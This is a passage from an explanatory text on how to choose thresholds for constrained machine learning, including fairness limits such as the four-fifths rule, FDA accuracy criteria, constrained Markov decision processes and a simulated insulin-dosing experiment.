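Thomas and colleagues explain that a gap of 0.27 grade points is large because most grades in these data lie near the top of the scale, so a small difference in grade separates many students. A university could use this fact to set its limit. Suppose it admits applicants whose predicted grade is above a cut-off, and each tenth of a point near the cut-off contains the predicted grades of 6% of women. If predictions for women are 0.27 too low relative to those for men, about 16% of women lose a place because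 of the error. With a gap of 0.05, about 3% do. An admissions office may find it easier to decide what share of women it is prepared to turn away by mistake than to choose a number of grade points, and it can convert that share into a limit in grade points.

The right limit therefore depends on what the university does with the predictions. If it used them only to decide whom to invite to an optional study course, it could reasonably accept a larger gap.

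### The four-fifths rule

Some thresholds come from a rule written for another purpose, such as California's 80% rule of 1971, also called the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies took longer to agree on a standard. Their disagreements had produced two sets of guidelines by the end of 1976, according to an official introduction archived by the Office of Justice Programs. In 1978 they adopted a single set, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contains the four-fifths rule.

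In its version of the guidelines, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, generally regards a ratio of hiring rates below four fifths as evidence that a hiring procedure has an adverse impact, meaning that it puts one group at a substantial disadvantage. The EEOC may disregard a lower ratio if the difference rests on very few people. For example, an employer who hires five out of ten men and three out of ten women has a ratio of 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. The EEOC may also find adverse impact at a higher ratio if the difference is unlikely to be due to chance and matters in practice. An employer who hires 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.84, but chance would almost never produce such a difference.

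An employer can keep a procedure found to have an adverse impact by validating it, for instance with evidence that it predicts job performance. The guidelines therefore use 0.8 to decide which procedures need justification. A programmer who puts 0.8 into a constraint function turns it into a limit with no exceptions, even for a procedure the employer could justify.

The rule has lost most of its support in federal enforcement since 2025. That April, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability, which can make an employer liable for a procedure's unintended effects on a group. Mondaq's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Title VII Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the EEOC told its staff to close all disparate-impact complaints by late September 2025.

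On 9 June 2026 Justice Department lawyers went further and concluded that the EEOC's guidelines conflict with the Constitution and with Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment (National Law Review, *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional*, 2026). They argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race or sex to avoid it. Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) quotes the opinion's claim that the guidelines place "a racial thumb on the scales".

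On 16 October 2026, the EEOC submitted for White House review a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of its guidelines, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The EEOC's agenda projected that the withdrawal would take effect in January 2027. The Labor Department had already rescinded its own version. In *We Get Contracting* (2026), a podcast published by the law firm Jackson Lewis on 27 November, a lawyer said employers could still use the guidelines' methods.

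The underlying law has not changed. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs and state regulators can still bring disparate-impact claims, and that the same statistics can serve as evidence of intentional discrimination. A ratio above 0.8 also never guaranteed safety from a claim. Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI* describes 2023 guidance in which the EEOC applied the guidelines to hiring algorithms but warned that meeting the four-fifths rule might not be enough.

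The Justice Department's argument is also relevant to constrained learning, because an algorithm that enforces a ratio between groups uses the race or sex of past applicants to choose a model, even if the finished model never receives that information. It is unclear whether a court would object to this. Estimating the ratio also requires records of applicants' race or sex, and a separate EEOC proposal would rescind the guidelines' record-keeping requirements. According to National Law Review, this proposal and a plan to end another reporting duty could together remove the main federal requirement to collect such data.

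A user can also choose a stricter ratio than the law suggests. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D* works through an example that predicts the credit risk of 1,000 people in a German data set, and raises the ratio from the toolkit interface's preset 0.8 to 0.9. The tutorial stresses that its definitions of fairness may not be the right ones in reality.

The tutorial's constraint also differs from the four-fifths rule in the outcome it compares, which can matter more than the change in threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. The rule compares the shares of each group that get the job, a good outcome, while the tutorial compares the shares that the model labels a high credit risk, a bad one. If a model labels 10% of men and 13% of women a high risk, the ratio is 0.77 and the model fails at either threshold. But the same model labels 90% of men and 87% of women a low risk, and that ratio is 0.97, which passes at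 both. A user who takes a threshold from a law therefore needs to apply it to the same quantity as the law does.

### No worse than the present system

When no outside source provides a threshold, a user can set it at the error rate of the system already in use. If a hospital's radiologists miss 8% of malignant tumours, the hospital can require that a new network miss no more than 8%. The case for this choice is that patients already face that risk, so replacing the radiologists with the network would not raise it.

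This reasoning justifies changing systems, but it does not justify the level of harm. In the grades experiment, a university that already used linear regression could set its limit at the present gap of 0.28. The neural network and the random forest would both have gaps just below that limit, so women would be hardly better off. If people object to the present system itself, for instance because it breaks the law, the present level is too weak a threshold. The user can then demand an improvement, such as a gap no larger than half the present one.

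A "no worse" requirement can also weaken over time. Suppose the hospital accepts a network that misses up to one percentage point more than the system it replaces, perhaps because the network is much cheaper. The first replacement may miss 9% of malignant tumours, the second 10% and the fifth 13%, although each meets the requirement. The hospital can prevent this by comparing every new network with the original system's 8%.

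In other cases, a threshold based on the present system is too strict. A bank that has never lent to people without a credit history has had no defaults among them. If it requires that defaults in this group not increase, it cannot lend to any of them. It would need a threshold from another source, such as the default rate among its existing customers.

### Accuracy criteria from regulators

Regulators of medical devices have to say in advance how accurate is accurate enough, and some of their criteria closely resemble behavioural constraints. One example concerns integrated continuous glucose monitors, sensors worn on the body that can send their readings straight to an automated insulin pump. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set criteria for them when it authorised the first such device, the Dexcom G6, in 2018, and they now stand in section 862.1355 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal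 Regulations. A manufacturer must compare the monitor's readings with laboratory-grade blood measurements and calculate the share of readings that come close enough. A lower 95% confidence bound on this share must exceed a set percentage:

| Monitor's reading | Share within the narrow band | Share within the wide band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 70 mg/dL | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
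| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |

Over the whole measuring range, the bound on the share of readings within 20% of the true value must also exceed 87%.

The first entry in the table corresponds to the constraint g = 0.85 − (share within 15 mg/dL), with a δ of 0.05. Because the lower confidence bound on the share has to exceed 85%, a monitor with exactly 85% of its low readings inside the band would fail. Its share has to exceed the threshold by at least the margin for sampling error, as in a Seldonian safety test.

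The narrow band controls typical accuracy, and the wide band limits how often a reading is badly wrong. Each glucose range has its own requirements, so a monitor can't make up for poor accuracy at low glucose, where an error can be dangerous, with good accuracy elsewhere. The FDA added an absolute rule for the worst errors. In the study data, no reading may be above 180 when the true value is below 70, or below 70 when the true value is above 180. An insulin pump that relied on a false high reading could give insulin to someone whose blood sugar was already too low.

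The FDA said these criteria were meant to ensure accuracy, reliability and clinical relevance. That explains why the criteria exist, but readers cannot tell from the regulation why the figure for low readings is 85% rather than 80% or 90%.

Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested a system that looks for eye damage caused by diabetes without a doctor interpreting the images, in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They set two endpoints in advance, a sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that the system detects) above 85% and a specificity (the share of patients without it that the system clears) above 82.5%. The higher threshold for sensitivity makes sense for screening, since a missed patient may lose sight while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit to a specialist.

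The system achieved a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Abràmoff and colleagues report that it exceeded both endpoints, and the FDA authorised it in 2018. Under the rule for glucose monitors, however, it would have passed only on specificity, because the lower bound on its sensitivity is below 85%. This is true even with the one-sided 95% bound used in that rule, which is about 83%.

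If the true sensitivity is 87.2%, a trial would need about 620 patients with the disease for the lower bound to reach 85%, roughly three times as many as this one had. A requirement of "at least 85%" can apply to the estimate or to the lower bound, and it is much stricter when it applies to the bound. Anyone who takes a threshold from a published trial needs to check which one the trial used.

### A cap derived from the cost of errors

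A user who knows roughly how much harm an error causes can work backwards from the total harm that is acceptable. Consider a clinic that scans 10,000 patients with suspected cancer a year, of whom 1,000 have a malignant tumour. Its doctors estimate that one missed tumour in ten leads to a death that earlier treatment would have prevented. If the clinic decides to accept at most five such deaths a year, the cap on the false negative rate is

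cap = 5 / (1,000 × 0.1) = 0.05.

The clinic can miss up to 50 tumours a year, or 5%. It states its reasoning for this limit, so others can dispute it. For example, someone who thinks that one missed tumour in five is fatal would calculate a limit of 2.5%.

A budget for total harm allows a higher miss rate when the disease is rarer. If only 100 of the 10,000 patients have a malignant tumour, the same calculation gives a cap of 50%. The total is still five deaths a year, but half of the patients with cancer could be wrongly told they don't have it. A clinic that wants to give each patient the same protection should therefore set its budget per patient with cancer. A total budget suits harms that accumulate, such as pollution from many small leaks.

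The clinic should also allow for δ. With a δ of 0.01, the worst case is a 1% chance of a network that misses every tumour. The clinic would have to lower the cap to about 4% to keep the expected miss rate at 5% in that case.

The clinic may also need to limit false alarms. Suppose it can afford follow-up tests for only 2,000 of the 9,000 patients with benign tumours, which caps the false positive rate at 22%. With the tumour scores from the Neyman–Pearson example, a cut-off that misses only 5% of malignant tumours has a false positive rate of 36%, or about 3,250 unnecessary follow-ups. A cut-off that keeps the false positive rate to 22% misses 11% of malignant tumours, which would mean about 11 deaths instead of five. No cut-off satisfies both caps, so the clinic has to find money for 1,250 more follow-ups, accept more deaths, or obtain a better scan.

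### Thresholds that no model can meet together

The clinic's two caps conflict because the scan is not accurate enough. Definitions of fairness can also conflict because the outcome being predicted is more common in one group than in another. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova showed that an imperfect classifier cannot then have the same false positive rate, false negative rate and precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) in both groups. More accurate predictions lessen this conflict but cannot remove it unless they are perfect.

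A small example shows why. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 in A and 200 in B are qualified. A classifier rejects 20% of the qualified and accepts 10% of the unqualified in both groups:

- In A it accepts 400 qualified and 50 unqualified applicants, so its precision is 89%.
- In B it accepts 160 qualified and 80 unqualified applicants, so its precision is 67%.

The error rates are equal, but group B has fewer qualified people and more unqualified people whom the classifier could accept by mistake. The classifier also accepts 45% of group A and 24% of group B, a ratio of 0.53, so it fails the four-fifths rule.

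The result rules out exact equality, but thresholds allow some difference. Thomas and colleagues limited five measures of unfairness in separate runs of their classification experiment. One classifier could satisfy all five limits here. If it rejects 25% of the qualified and accepts 8% of the unqualified in A, and rejects 10% and accepts 20% in B, it accepts 41.5% of A and 34% of B:

| Measure | Value | Limit |
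| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio of the shares accepted | 0.82 | At least 0.8 |
| Difference in the shares accepted | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Difference in false negative rates | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Difference in false positive rates | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Sum of the two differences in error rates | 0.27 | 0.35 |

This lowers precision, which none of the five limits covers. Precision is now 90% in A but only 53% in B, so almost half of the people accepted from B are unqualified. The employer would also probably need a different cut-off for each group, which conflicts with another definition that Thomas and colleagues list, one requiring the model to be trained without access to group membership. Whether thresholds conflict therefore depends on how tight they are, and removing a conflict often requires giving up something that no threshold covers.

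In simple cases, a user can calculate in advance whether two thresholds are compatible. The job applicants' gaps in average errors and average predictions always differ by 2, so limits on the size of the two gaps can both be met only if they add up to at least 2. An employer who limits the gap in errors to 0.1 has to allow a gap of 1.9 in predictions.

Most users can't do this calculation and will only see "No Solution Found". Seldonian ML lists the likely causes as poor search settings, too little data, or constraints that are too strict. It recommends running the algorithm many times on samples of different sizes drawn from the same data, and its loan example uses 750 runs. If the algorithm returns a solution more often as the samples grow, more data will probably help. If it never returns one at any size, the constraints are more likely to be too strict, although a much larger data set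 might still produce a solution.

### Relaxing a limit by a stated rule

Users who get no solution usually loosen a requirement, so it helps to decide beforehand which one, for example by ranking the requirements by priority. The clinic could fix the cap on missed tumours and let the cap on false alarms rise in steps of five percentage points until a model passes. If it ran a separate test for each step, it would have to divide δ among the steps.

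In *Resilient Constrained Learning* (2023), Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon propose a rule that sets each limit according to how hard it is to meet. The user specifies a penalty that rises faster the further a limit is relaxed. The algorithm relaxes the limit until relaxing it slightly more would increase the penalty by at least as much as it would improve the objective.

In the job applicant example, the employer's limit on the gap is 0.1, and the penalty for relaxing it by u is, say, 3.5u². From the exact calculation, raising the limit slightly from 0.1 + u lowers the MSE at a rate of 1 − 1.5(0.1 + u), while the penalty rises at a rate of 7u. The two rates are equal at u = 0.1, so the limit becomes 0.2 and the MSE falls from 0.91 to 0.83. If the noise in the résumé scores has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the original limit is much harder to meet, and the same rule gives a limit of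 0.47.

The rule suits negotiable requirements, and the user doesn't have to guess which of many limits is unrealistic. But it brings back the difficulty of choosing a penalty weight. Minimising the MSE plus 3.5u² is the same as adding a squared penalty with a weight of 3.5 on any gap above 0.1, and an employer has no more reason to pick 3.5 than any other number. The final limit also depends on the data, so the employer can't promise applicants beforehand that the gap will be at most 0.1, or even 0.2. A user whose requirement is firm should prefer getting no solution to getting one that relaxes the limit.

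### Why the number has to come before the test

A user who sees the test result before choosing the threshold can pick one that the model passes. Suppose the employer's limit on the gap is 0.1 and the upper confidence bound for the candidate model is 0.13, so the employer raises the limit to 0.13 and uses the model. The employer can still claim that the gap is at most 0.13, because the bound is correct with a probability of 95% whatever the employer decides afterwards. But if the employer always raised the limit to match the result, the limit wouldn't constrain anything, and nearly all the employer's models could exceed the original 0.1 even though δ was 0.05.

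Choosing the measure after the test is worse because it also undermines the statistical guarantee. Suppose a classifier breaks all five fairness limits in the table above. If the user tests each limit with a δ of 0.05 and then adopts whichever one the classifier passed as the requirement, the chance of approving the classifier can be as high as 25%, just as with five attempts on the same safety data.

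The user still needs to know how much a limit will reduce the model's accuracy, which depends on the data. The user can learn this from the candidate data or from earlier years' records, because neither is used in the safety test. Seldonian ML recommends repeated runs for diagnosing why no solution was found, but in the loan tutorial these runs use the whole data set, including the part reserved for the safety test. A user who changes a limit or a measure because of those runs should therefore test the next model on new data.

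### Who decides

A precise threshold can make a value judgement look like a technical finding. Thomas and colleagues say that they chose the limits in their classification experiment for illustration and that the application would normally determine them. Seldonian ML repeated the experiment with a limit of 0.2 on the difference in positive predictions and attributed that limit to Thomas and colleagues, who had used 0.15. The error did not reflect any change in the students, and it shows how easily a threshold can change unnoticed when no reason is given for it.

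Defenders of constraints can reply that the judgement is even harder to see in a penalty weight. A rejected applicant can argue that a gap of 0.05 grade points should be smaller, but would have little basis for disputing a penalty weight of 0.85. The history of the four-fifths rule supports this reply. Agencies and employers' lawyers have argued about the rule for decades, and the Justice Department was able to attack it in 2026 because anyone can see what it requires.

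The reply is right as a comparison, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Readers can't tell from a 5% limit on missed tumours that it leads to 3,250 unnecessary follow-ups, or from a ratio of 0.9 whether it applies to people who get the loan or people who are refused. To make the judgement visible, a user would have to publish the threshold along with the measure, the reason for the number and its estimated adverse effects.

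Publishing the number also leaves open who should choose it. The Seldonian framework gives that choice to the user of the algorithm, who is often not the person at risk. This matters less in UMass Amherst's example of a medical researcher who wants no increase in low blood sugar, because the patient wants the same thing. But an employer who sets a limit on its own unfairness has a reason to set it high. The case for letting a regulator or the people affected choose the threshold is strongest where harm falls on people other than the user, as in hiring and lending. For glucose monitors, the FDA already sets the percentages, and manufacturers decide only how to meet them.

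| Quantity | Threshold | Who set it | Ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in average grade errors between men and women | At most 0.05 grade points | Thomas and colleagues | Units of the outcome |
| Ratio of hiring rates | At least 0.8 | California committee, later federal agencies | Custom, then federal guidelines |
| Ratio of shares labelled a high credit risk | At least 0.9 | Seldonian ML | Example, stricter than the preset 0.8 |
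| Prevalence of low blood sugar | No higher than at present | Thomas and colleagues | Present practice |
| Glucose readings below 70 mg/dL that are within 15 mg/dL of the true value | Lower confidence bound above 85% | FDA | Accuracy, reliability and clinical relevance |
| Sensitivity and specificity of eye screening | Above 85% and above 82.5% | Abràmoff and colleagues | Endpoints fixed before the trial |
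| Malignant tumours missed | At most 5% | The clinic in the example | At most five preventable deaths a year |

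## Limits on systems that act over time

Each dose from an insulin pump changes the blood sugar that the pump will measure before the next dose, whereas a model that predicts grades has no effect on the students whose records it learns from. For systems like the pump, the solution θ is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The reward is a number that scores each action, and a history is the record of one complete run. The same policy can produce both harmless and harmful histories, so whoever sets a limit must decide whether it applies to the average over histories, to each history or to each action.

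### Constrained Markov decision processes

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe the world as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of moving to each next state, and the reward for each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. A constrained Markov decision process, for which Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard treatment, adds one or more costs with limits. The task is to find the policy that maximises

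E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every cost i.

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, and cᵢ is a cost. The expected total cost minus the threshold dᵢ is a constraint function g.

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. This is often harmless for rewards but can be dangerous for costs, because a policy can meet the limit by postponing harm. With a γ of 0.9, a harm at step 50 counts only 0.5% as much as the same harm at the start. A user who cares equally about early and late harm should set γ very close to 1 for the cost, or limit the undiscounted average cost per step.

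If the user knows all the probabilities, a computer can find the best policy efficiently. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, describes each policy by the discounted share of time it spends on each pair of state and action. The expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these shares, so finding the best policy is a linear programme, which standard software handles well. Usually the probabilities are unknown, and the algorithm has to learn from experience, for example by adjusting Lagrange multipliers as it goes.

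### Limits on the average, on each run and on each step

The standard definition limits an expected total. Suppose a warehouse robot makes runs of 100 steps, and every step inside an area reserved for people costs 1. The operator could set any of three limits:

- On average, the robot spends at most one step per run inside the area.
- The robot enters the area in at most 5% of runs.
- The robot never enters the area.

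A robot with an independent 1% chance of being inside the area at each step exactly meets the limit on the average. But it enters the area in 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of runs, so it breaks the other two limits. A robot that stays out in 95% of runs and spends 20 steps inside in the rest has the same average and meets the first two limits, although people in the warehouse might well find it more alarming.

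An operator can turn the limit on runs into a limit on an expected cost by assigning a cost of 1 to the first entry in each run and 0 to later ones. The expected cost then equals the probability that the robot enters at all during a run. The state has to record whether the robot has already been inside, because otherwise the cost would depend on the past.

*Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) deals with limits that must hold at every step. These limits are easy to impose in a small, fully known world. The designer deletes every forbidden action, then every action that could lead to a state with no permitted action left, and solves an ordinary problem with the actions that remain. But if the floor is slippery and every route carries some risk of sliding into the forbidden area, no policy can satisfy the limit. A ban on low blood sugar would have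 the same problem.

### A limit that no penalty weight can express

A limit on an average can require a policy that acts partly at random. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut, with a reward of 1 and a harm of 1, or a detour, with a reward and harm of 0. Expected harm must be at most 0.3 per trip. If a policy takes the shortcut with probability p, its expected reward and expected harm are both p, so the best permitted policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.3.

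With a penalty weight λ on harm, the total is

p − λp = (1 − λ)p.

The total is highest when the robot always takes the short cut if λ is below 1, and when it never does if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 the total is zero for every p, so the 30% policy ties with all the others, and no value of λ makes it the single best policy.

The two-state example in the blog post shows that the best policy can also depend on how often the system starts in each state. Suppose the system starts on the left 80% of the time and on the right 20% of the time, and only the first step counts. Starting on the right earns 1 on both the objective and a second measure, which must average at least 0. On the left, the system can stay, which earns nothing, or move, which adds 1 to the objective and subtracts 1 from the second measure. If it moves with probability q, the second measure averages 0.2 − 0.8q, so q can be at most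 0.25. If the system started on the left only 60% of the time, q could be as high as about 0.67, even though the options on the left are the same, because more starts on the right would raise the second measure's average.

Randomisation is never needed in an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a best policy that picks one definite action in each state, whatever the starting point. In the example, the best permitted non-random policy always stays on the left and averages 0.2 on the objective, half as much as the randomised one. According to the post, randomisation can be "too hard to sell", because engineers would struggle to explain why a car or a website acted at random. But ruling it out makes the calculation much harder. Checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

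### Whether reward is enough

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. The 30% policy looks like a counterexample, and there are more general ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no reward based only on the current state and action can express some tasks in some environments, and gives efficient algorithms for checking whether such a reward exists. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a reward that stays the same over time cannot express a broad class of goals that includes constrained problems.

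*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what the hypothesis assumes. It proves that a reward can represent preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories, if and only if those preferences obey five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of rational choice, and the fifth concerns how delay affects preferences.

A firm limit breaks two of the standard axioms. If policy A takes the short cut on 30% of trips, B on none and C on 40%, someone who wants the highest reward within a 30% limit prefers A to B, and both to C.

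- The independence axiom requires that if A is better than B, a coin toss between A and C is better than one between B and C. But the first toss gives short cuts on 35% of trips, which breaks the limit, and the second gives 20%, which does not.
- The continuity axiom requires that some mixture of A and C be exactly as good as B. Every mixture that includes any C breaks the limit and is worse than B, while A alone is better than B.

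A defender of the hypothesis could answer that such preferences are unreasonable, since few people would accept a harm of 0.3 and then refuse 0.3001 whatever the reward. That is true of most people's values, but a limit is often an instruction to somebody else. A city may cap near misses at 0.3 per trip because it does not trust the delivery company to weigh near misses against parcels, even if it does not believe that anything special happens at 0.3.

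Another answer is to let the reward change during learning. Suppose the algorithm uses the usual multiplier update with a step size of 0.1, which raises λ by 0.07 after each round in which the robot takes the short cut and lowers it by 0.03 after each round with the detour. λ climbs to about 1 and then hovers there, which is possible only if the robot takes the short cut in 30% of rounds. This switching gives the right answer if the user keeps the policies from all the rounds and draws one at random for each trip, but using only the last policy would be wrong. Similar switching was a failure in the earlier example with three models because the user wanted a single model.

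A designer can also give the system a memory. If the robot makes ten trips a day and the state includes a count of the day's short cuts, a penalty of 2 for every short cut after the third makes exactly three the best choice. The average harm is 0.3 without a coin toss, and no day has more than three near misses, which the original limit did not guarantee. This seems the most useful of the three replies, but it only helps when one system makes the same decision many times. It also requires the designer to write the threshold into the reward, as with the penalties on excess discussed earlier.

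The counterexample therefore holds for a fixed reward on the original states, and defenders of the hypothesis can avoid it by changing the reward or the states. This is of little help to an engineer, because a suitable reward may exist but be too complicated for anyone to write down. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that the hypothesis should not restrict how people design systems, even if it is true.

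### Testing a policy that nobody has tried

A constrained Markov decision process says which policy is best but not how to certify one from limited data. For that, Thomas and colleagues use the constraint function

g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ],

where H is a history, θ₀ is the present policy and r′ is a second reward that is lower for worse histories. This is the "no worse than the present system" form again. If r′ is −1 for a day with dangerously low blood sugar and 0 for any other day, and such days fall from 5% to 3%, g is −0.05 + 0.03 = −0.02.

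Estimating the second term is the hard part. According to the UMass tutorial, a user can check a new regression line against old data but cannot check a new policy this way, because a different policy would have produced different data. The records show only what happened after the doses the patient took, which may differ from the doses the new policy would have given.

Importance sampling avoids this problem by reweighting the old histories, as conformal policy control does with the safe policy's records. Suppose the present policy gives a large dose 20% of the time and a small one 80% of the time, and the new policy would give the large dose 60% of the time. Each large dose then has a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each small one has a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A history's weight is the product of the weights of its decisions. With one dose at each of three daily meals, a day of large doses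 has a weight of 3³ = 27, and a day of small doses has a weight of 0.5³ = 0.125.

The estimate is right on average, as long as the present policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might take. But its variance grows quickly with the number of decisions. In this example, the average squared weight is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 2 for one decision, and it doubles with each further decision. Dividing the number of histories by this figure gives a rough idea of how many histories from the new policy would be equally informative:

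| Decisions per history | Average squared weight | What 1,000 old histories are worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 500 |
| 3 | 8 | 125 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 |

The errors also tend to make the new policy look safer than it is. A typical history of ten decisions contains two large doses and has a weight of about 0.035, while a few rare histories have weights in the hundreds or thousands. If the data include none of these rare histories, the estimated harm of the new policy will be much too low. The spread of the estimates will also be too low, so the margin based on Student's t will be too narrow to reveal the problem. Hoeffding's inequality remains valid, but it has to allow for a weight of up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and would require an impractical amount of data.

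One remedy is to cap the weights, as conformal policy control does. Another, which Thomas and colleagues used in their insulin experiment, is to make only one random choice per day.

### The insulin experiment

People with type 1 diabetes do not produce enough insulin and have to inject it. Before a meal, a program called a bolus calculator works out the dose:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR.

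The settings CF and CR differ from person to person. With a target of 108 mg/dL, someone with a blood sugar reading of 158 who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate gets 10 units of insulin if CF is 12.5 and CR is 10, and about 12 units if CF is 10 and CR is 8.5. Lower settings mean more insulin and a greater risk of low blood sugar.

Thomas and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could improve these settings for one simulated patient, adult#003. They used a simulator of human metabolism that the FDA accepts in place of animal trials for early tests of treatments. Each history covered one day, with three meals of random size at random times and a blood sugar reading every minute.

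They assumed that a doctor had proposed a range of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. Each day, the calculator used one pair of settings drawn at random from this range. The range contained good settings, with CR near 10, and harmful ones, with CR near 8.5. The algorithm could narrow the range to any of 27 smaller ones, each a quarter of the size. Importance sampling is then very simple. To estimate how a smaller range would perform, the algorithm averages the results from the days whose settings fell inside it. A year of data gives about 91 such days for each range.

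Thomas and colleagues also used a control variate to reduce the noise. They used a second, similar simulated patient to predict how each day would go, and the algorithm used these predictions to remove some of the variation due to meals. This made the estimates more precise, even though the predictions could not be used to choose settings directly, because the second patient's best settings would have caused frequent low blood sugar in the first.

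The objective was to keep blood sugar near 108, and it penalised a reading below the target twice as heavily as one equally far above it. The constraint required that the penalty for readings below 108 be no worse than under the doctor's range, with a δ of 0.05. The algorithm tested all 27 ranges on all the data, rather than holding some back to test a single candidate. It divided δ equally among 28 bounds, one for each range and one for the doctor's. Each bound therefore had a failure probability of about 0.0018, which made the margins nearly 1.8 times as wide as with the full 0.05. Of the ranges that passed, the algorithm returned the one with the best estimated objective.

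The comparison algorithm used the same data, objective and estimates but no constraint, and returned the range with the best estimate. Thomas and colleagues ran both algorithms 200 times for each amount of data, from five days to a year, and simulated 500 further days to evaluate each result.

The unconstrained algorithm often made low blood sugar worse, despite the penalty in its objective, while the constrained algorithm never did in any trial. The constrained algorithm sometimes returned a new range after one month and always did after five months (given in the supplement as "roughly 180 days", which is closer to six months). Every range it returned also scored better on the objective, although the constraint did not require this. Under the doctor's range, the patient spent about 1% of the time at or below 70 mg/dL, and every new range reduced this.

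With no failures in 200 trials, the true failure rate for this patient is probably below 1.5%. But the experiment is limited evidence about penalties, because the unconstrained algorithm's mistakes came mostly from noise. The ranges that increased low blood sugar also scored worse on its own objective, and an algorithm that picks the best of 27 rough estimates often picks one that looks best only by chance. With about 75 days of data, the unconstrained algorithm made low blood sugar worse in no more than about 5% of trials, and at roughly the same point the constrained algorithm began to return new ranges frequently. The constraint therefore mattered most in the first two or three months, when the constrained algorithm usually kept the doctor's range and the unconstrained one risked choosing a worse one.

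A second experiment tests the separation of objective and constraint more directly. Thomas and colleagues kept the objective but changed the constraint to forbid any increase in the time spent with high blood sugar, at or above 180 mg/dL. For this patient, every range that improved the objective also increased that time. The constrained algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in all 32 trials. The unconstrained one increased the time with high blood sugar even with a year of data.

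Thomas and colleagues then repeated the experiments on all ten adults in the simulator, with four different constraints. The constrained algorithm's failure rate stayed well below 5%, while the unconstrained algorithm failed frequently. But they ran only 32 trials per case, and an algorithm with a true failure rate of 5% has a 19% chance of completing 32 trials without a failure, so the consistency across patients is more convincing than any single case.

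Thomas and colleagues ran all of this in simulation and present it as a proof of principle, not a treatment. Their calculator did not account for insulin still active from earlier doses, and the simulated patients never exercised. They acknowledge that conventional control methods already work well in commercial insulin pumps, and suggest that an algorithm like theirs could fine-tune the settings of such systems.

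The guarantee also does not cover harm to the patient while the algorithm collects data. The algorithm can only learn about settings that someone has tried, so the patient has to spend some days on poor settings. Those days also set the baseline for a new range, so a doctor who would have chosen one good pair of settings and kept it might have caused less low blood sugar than the algorithm.

### Specifying behaviour by how often it occurs

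Roy and colleagues used constraints more for convenience than for safety. They were working with the games company Ubisoft on characters that learn to move through a virtual world, and wanted to let designers specify how a character should behave without repeatedly adjusting its reward.

They first measured how badly penalties scale. A character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time, and keeping its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. For each requirement they tried seven penalty weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, in every combination:

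| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did the task well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Roy and colleagues instead gave each behaviour an indicator cost, which is 1 at every step where the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of time the character spends on that behaviour, so a designer can choose the threshold without looking at any data. With other kinds of cost, researchers sometimes had to train an unconstrained system first to find out what a typical value was. Roy and colleagues gave every step equal weight in the average, which avoids the problem with discounted harm.

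| Behaviour | Largest permitted share of time |
| --- | --- |
| Not looking at the marker | 10% |
| Off the ground | 40% |
| In lava | 1% |
| Above the speed limit | 1% |
| Below the minimum energy | 1% |

Swapping an indicator's 0 and 1 is also an easy way to require the opposite behaviour. Changing a penalty into a bonus is riskier, because a bonus at every step may lead the character to put off reaching the goal, and a penalty at every step may lead it to try to end the run early.

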